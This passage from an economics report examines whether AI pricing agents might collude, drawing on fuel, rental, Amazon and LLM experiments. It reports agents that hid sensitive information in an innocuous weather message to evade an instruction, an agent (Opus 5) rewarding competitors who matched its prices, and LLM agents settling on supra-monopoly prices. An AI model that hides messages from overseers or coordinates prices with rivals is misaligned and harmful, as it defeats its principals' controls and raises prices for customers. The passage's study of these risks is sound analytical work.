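The effect of how similar the goods are is harder to judge. A seller of identical goods gains more by undercutting, but also has more to lose in a price war. Conventional programs in Bichler and colleagues' market for identical goods nearly always competed, while some language-model agents didn't. When goods differ, sellers first have to recognise a price cut. A hotel that sees a rival offer a room with breakfast for €110 must decide whether this undercuts its own room at €100 without breakfast. A fixed rule can't judge that, but a language model can read both offers. Agents could therefore monitor rivals closely in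 markets where earlier software had little to compare, and the fuel studies don't cover such markets.

The biggest difference between AI agents and the software in the field studies is that agents can propose deals to each other, as those in Vending-Bench Arena did by email. *AI and collusion* (2026), an article by Britain's competition authority, the CMA, cites an experiment by Motwani and colleagues in which agents told not to share sensitive information directly learned to hide it in a harmless-looking message about the weather. A firm can block its agent from contacting competitors, but an agent that haggles with suppliers has to send messages, and some suppliers also sell to the public, which can make them competitors too.

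Human approval is a weak safeguard, and its strength varies. Apartment managers reportedly accept most of their software's recommendations. Hotels "frequently override" theirs, according to the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research centre that supported the defendants in the hotel cases. Approval also slows reactions. If a person signs off on prices once a day, a rival that undercuts gains the full 50 again. But firms have a reason to drop human approval if it loses them sales.

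Fuel stations and apartment buildings take years to build, whereas an online shop can open in a day, so findings from fuel and rental markets may overstate how long agents could keep online prices high. In comments to Canada's competition authority, ICLE argues that cheap pricing tools also help small firms enter, because those firms no longer need a pricing department. But new shops often win their first customers by undercutting established sellers, which is harder when those sellers match their prices within minutes.

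Contact across many markets can help sellers coordinate, but only if the markets differ. Suppose two sellers compete in two markets, and each earns 50 a day per market. Each notices the other's price cut after one day in the first market and after four days in the second, and responds with a three-day price war. In the second market alone, undercutting gains 200 and the war costs 150, so the high price won't last. If the other seller responds with a war in both markets, the cost rises to 300. Undercutting then doesn't pay, even if the seller also cuts its price in the first market on the fourth day and gains another 50.

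If the rival took four days to notice a price cut in either market, linking the markets wouldn't help, because a seller could undercut in both at once and gain 400. The economists Bernheim and Whinston established the general result in 1990.

An agent that runs a shop's whole catalogue could base its terms in one market on a rival's behaviour in another more easily than separate rules for each product could. Opus 5 did something similar in the July vending trial when it offered wholesale discounts to competitors who followed its retail prices. German fuel brands also compete with each other in many towns, but Assad and colleagues analysed each local market separately, so their results don't show whether this affected prices.

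### Why early studies may miss later effects

Assad and colleagues found that margins rose by almost 40 percent where every station adopted pricing software, and not at all where only some did. If we round the rise to 40 percent and each of two sellers adopts the software independently with probability *a*, both adopt it with probability *a*², and the average rise in margins is 40% × *a*². With three sellers, it is 40% × *a*³.

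| Share of sellers that adopt | Two-seller markets where both adopt | Average rise, two sellers | Average rise, three sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| 90% | 81% | 32.4% | 29.2% |

The first row is close to Germany's position at the end of 2018. A 1.6 percent rise in a typical margin of 8.5 cents a litre is about a seventh of a cent, which would be hard to see in average prices. At 90 percent adoption, the rise is almost three cents. Surveys cited by ICLE found that 20 percent of Norwegian firms and 17 percent of Danish online retailers used pricing algorithms around 2020, so studies from those years mostly describe markets near the top of the table.

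The Amazon evidence carries a similar warning, since repricing software lowered prices at first and raised them only once some sellers adopted resetting.

The forecast for 90 percent depends on several assumptions, any of which could fail:

- Competitors may adopt together. According to the White House's *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024), the use of rent-setting software varies widely between metropolitan areas. If half of all cities have 40 percent adoption and the rest have none, the average is still 20 percent, but both sellers adopt in 8 percent of pairs instead of 4. Early studies would then miss less of the effect.
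- Adoption by one seller may also change prices. In Brown and MacKay's model, a single fast seller raises both sellers' prices, and these can fall again once the other seller catches up. Wider adoption would then help customers.
- The first adopters may have had the most to gain, in which case 40 percent is too high for the rest.
- A holdout may matter less in a larger market. With ten sellers and 90 percent adoption, all ten have the software only 35 percent of the time. In Germany one station without it was enough to prevent the increase in a market of three, but that doesn't show what one seller in ten would do.
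- Customers, new competitors and authorities are more likely to respond to a rise of three cents than to a seventh of a cent.

The table also assumes that agents would have the same effect as the German software of 2017. Their effect could be larger, because they can communicate, or smaller, if their owners tell them not to coordinate.

### Sharing a model and sharing a vendor

Competitors that adopt agents will often use the same language model. Suppose three models have 50, 30 and 20 percent of the market and sellers choose independently. The chance that two sellers run the same model is

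0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38, or 38 percent.

With only three models available, at least two of any four sellers must share one, but all four run the same model only about 7 percent of the time. Most markets with several sellers would therefore have a mix of models, so Lee's mixed markets are a better guide to them than the single-model markets.

The vendors of rent-setting software were much more concentrated. After RealPage bought its main competitor in 2017, more than 95 percent of adopters were its customers, according to Calder-Wang and Kim. Two randomly chosen adopters would have shared a vendor about 90 percent of the time, though RealPage kept running its two programs separately.

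Sharing a model is different from sharing a vendor that pools competitors' data. Suppose both cable shops from the first section use the same language model. Shop A's agent sees A's sales and B's public price, and can work out from them that €8 is A's best price. B's agent does the same with B's records. Neither agent has the other shop's sales data or instructions, and each tries to earn the most for its own shop.

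A vendor with both shops' records can also see how few sales the shops would lose by raising prices together. It can raise both prices to €10 on the same day, so neither shop has to go first and hope the other follows.

Calder-Wang and Kim's results concern this second arrangement. Joint pricing fitted the rents better among buildings that used the same program, but the study found no significant sign of it between buildings that used different programs, even though the two programs did much the same job in the same cities. These results don't suggest that two shops will coordinate just because the same company trained their agents' model. The study's closest case is LRO, whose customers entered their own data, though some of it was allegedly nonpublic.

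A shared model could still help agents find a common price. In Lee's experiment, all 220 agents running Claude Haiku 4.5 opened at $2.50, and all 220 running Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite opened at $3.00, before any of them had seen what the others charged. Both prices are above the monopoly level.

An agent that knows its rival is a copy of itself might also reason that the rival will make the same price cuts it does, so cutting would look pointless from the start. Lee didn't tell the agents which models their rivals ran, so the experiment doesn't test this.

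So far, the measured effect of sharing a model is small. According to Lee, *Institutional AI* found broadly similar levels of collusion between agents from the same provider and agents from different providers. Lee's own comparison of mixed and single-model markets found no significant difference overall.

The distinction would disappear if a model's provider also offered a pricing service that drew on competing shops' confidential records. The CMA warns that a firm may be breaking the law if it can reasonably expect a recommendation to draw on a competitor's confidential information, even if nobody has said so.

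The adoption forecast also depends on whether the German increase required a shared vendor. Harrington (2024) notes that many German fuel stations adopted software from one vendor, a2i Systems. Suppose margins rise only when both stations use the same vendor, and three vendors have shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent. At 90 percent adoption, both stations would then share a vendor in 31 percent of pairs (0.81 × 0.38). Margins would rise by about 12 percent on average, compared with 32 percent if a shared vendor were not required.

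Shared vendors may have been less common elsewhere. ICLE cites a 2020 Dutch survey in which 80 percent of the firms with pricing algorithms had developed their own. Few retailers will train their own language model, so shared models will probably be much more common than shared vendors were.

### The case for expecting more coordination

The legal scholars Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke warned about algorithmic collusion in 2016 and 2017, before the main field studies existed. The CMA summarises their four scenarios. In the first, people agree on prices and let software carry out the agreement. In the second, competitors share a program or data hub. In the third, competitors separately use programs that react predictably to each other. In the fourth, advanced systems learn to coordinate without anyone intending it.

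Later evidence fits all four, though its strength varies. David Topkins pleaded guilty to the first, and the rent study is consistent with the second. Repricing rules on Amazon resemble the third. The stations in the German fuel study could be an example of the fourth, if their software did learn.

Agents could take any of these routes, since they can email a competitor, rely on a shared service, follow a rule, or work out for themselves that a price war would be costly. The field studies may therefore describe an early and limited version of the problem. German margins rose when only a fifth of stations had the software, and neither that software nor the repricing rules on Amazon could negotiate. Agents can negotiate, and a larger share of sellers could adopt them.

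Marty and Warin (2025), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, describe the danger as "Oligopoly 2.0". Because programs respond to each other instantly, a price cut brings no lasting advantage, and programs that learn this stop cutting prices. They add that AI algorithms increasingly favour what has already worked over trying alternatives, which can keep prices high even without any threat of punishment. Lee's Claude and Gemini agents behaved much like this and almost stopped changing their prices after about 30 rounds.

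However, Marty and Warin overstate one of the field studies. They cite Brown and MacKay as showing that retailers with pricing algorithms charge more than those without. In the allergy-drug data, the retailers that updated prices fastest had the lowest prices. The claim that these retailers lead slower ones to charge more comes from Brown and MacKay's model.

### The case for doubt

In 2018, the economists Kai-Uwe Kühn and Steven Tadelis, and separately Ulrich Schwalbe, argued that collusion would be harder for algorithms than lawyers assumed. Sellers can sustain many different prices, and programs that observe only prices have no obvious way to settle on one. Schwalbe pointed to laboratory experiments in which communication was vital to collusion in markets with more than two sellers.

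They too wrote before the main field studies, but later results fit their argument fairly well. Fuel margins rose most clearly in markets with two or three stations, where sellers have few rivals to coordinate with. In apartments, the signs of joint pricing were among customers of the same program, which could coordinate prices for them.

ICLE argues that pricing algorithms strengthen tendencies a market already has rather than create new ones, so competitive markets stay competitive. It reads the German study as evidence that competition softened without any agreement, in the kind of market where people could already coordinate. Clark and Ershov, who co-wrote that study, write that adoption "may have softened competition". ICLE also stresses that rent-setting software lowered rents in the recession. It says that no authority has yet proved that an algorithm created and sustained collusion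 that human sellers would not have reached.

The best additional evidence comes from airlines. Chen and Jeziorski found that both airlines and passengers gained when competing airlines adjusted fares over time. This is partly because an airline with many empty seats has to fill them before departure, so it reacts more aggressively to competitors. Agents that sell hotel rooms or fresh food would face the same pressure. In most of the pricing experiments, sellers could not run out of stock or be left with unsold goods, so those experiments may make coordination look easier than it is.

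But even if software only accelerates existing tendencies, the effect on customers can be large, because a market can be prone to coordination for years without much of it occurring. The German two-station markets had public prices and few competitors before the software arrived, and margins still rose sharply where both stations adopted it.

ICLE also recommends judging software by whether its conduct would be legal if "a guy named Bob" did it by hand. That may be a reasonable legal test, but it doesn't help to predict prices, because software can match a competitor's price cut on 5,000 products at any hour and a person working by hand can't.

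Language models weaken some of the older objections to the idea that algorithms can coordinate prices. Schwalbe argued that sellers need to communicate to coordinate, but agents can write to each other in ordinary language. Kühn and Tadelis argued that sellers lack a common starting point, but agents that run the same model may have one. When Lee put four different models in one market, though, they opened at different prices and captured only 2 percent of the monopoly gain. Nobody has yet repeated that test with agents that can message each other, which is the change most likely to make them coordinate.
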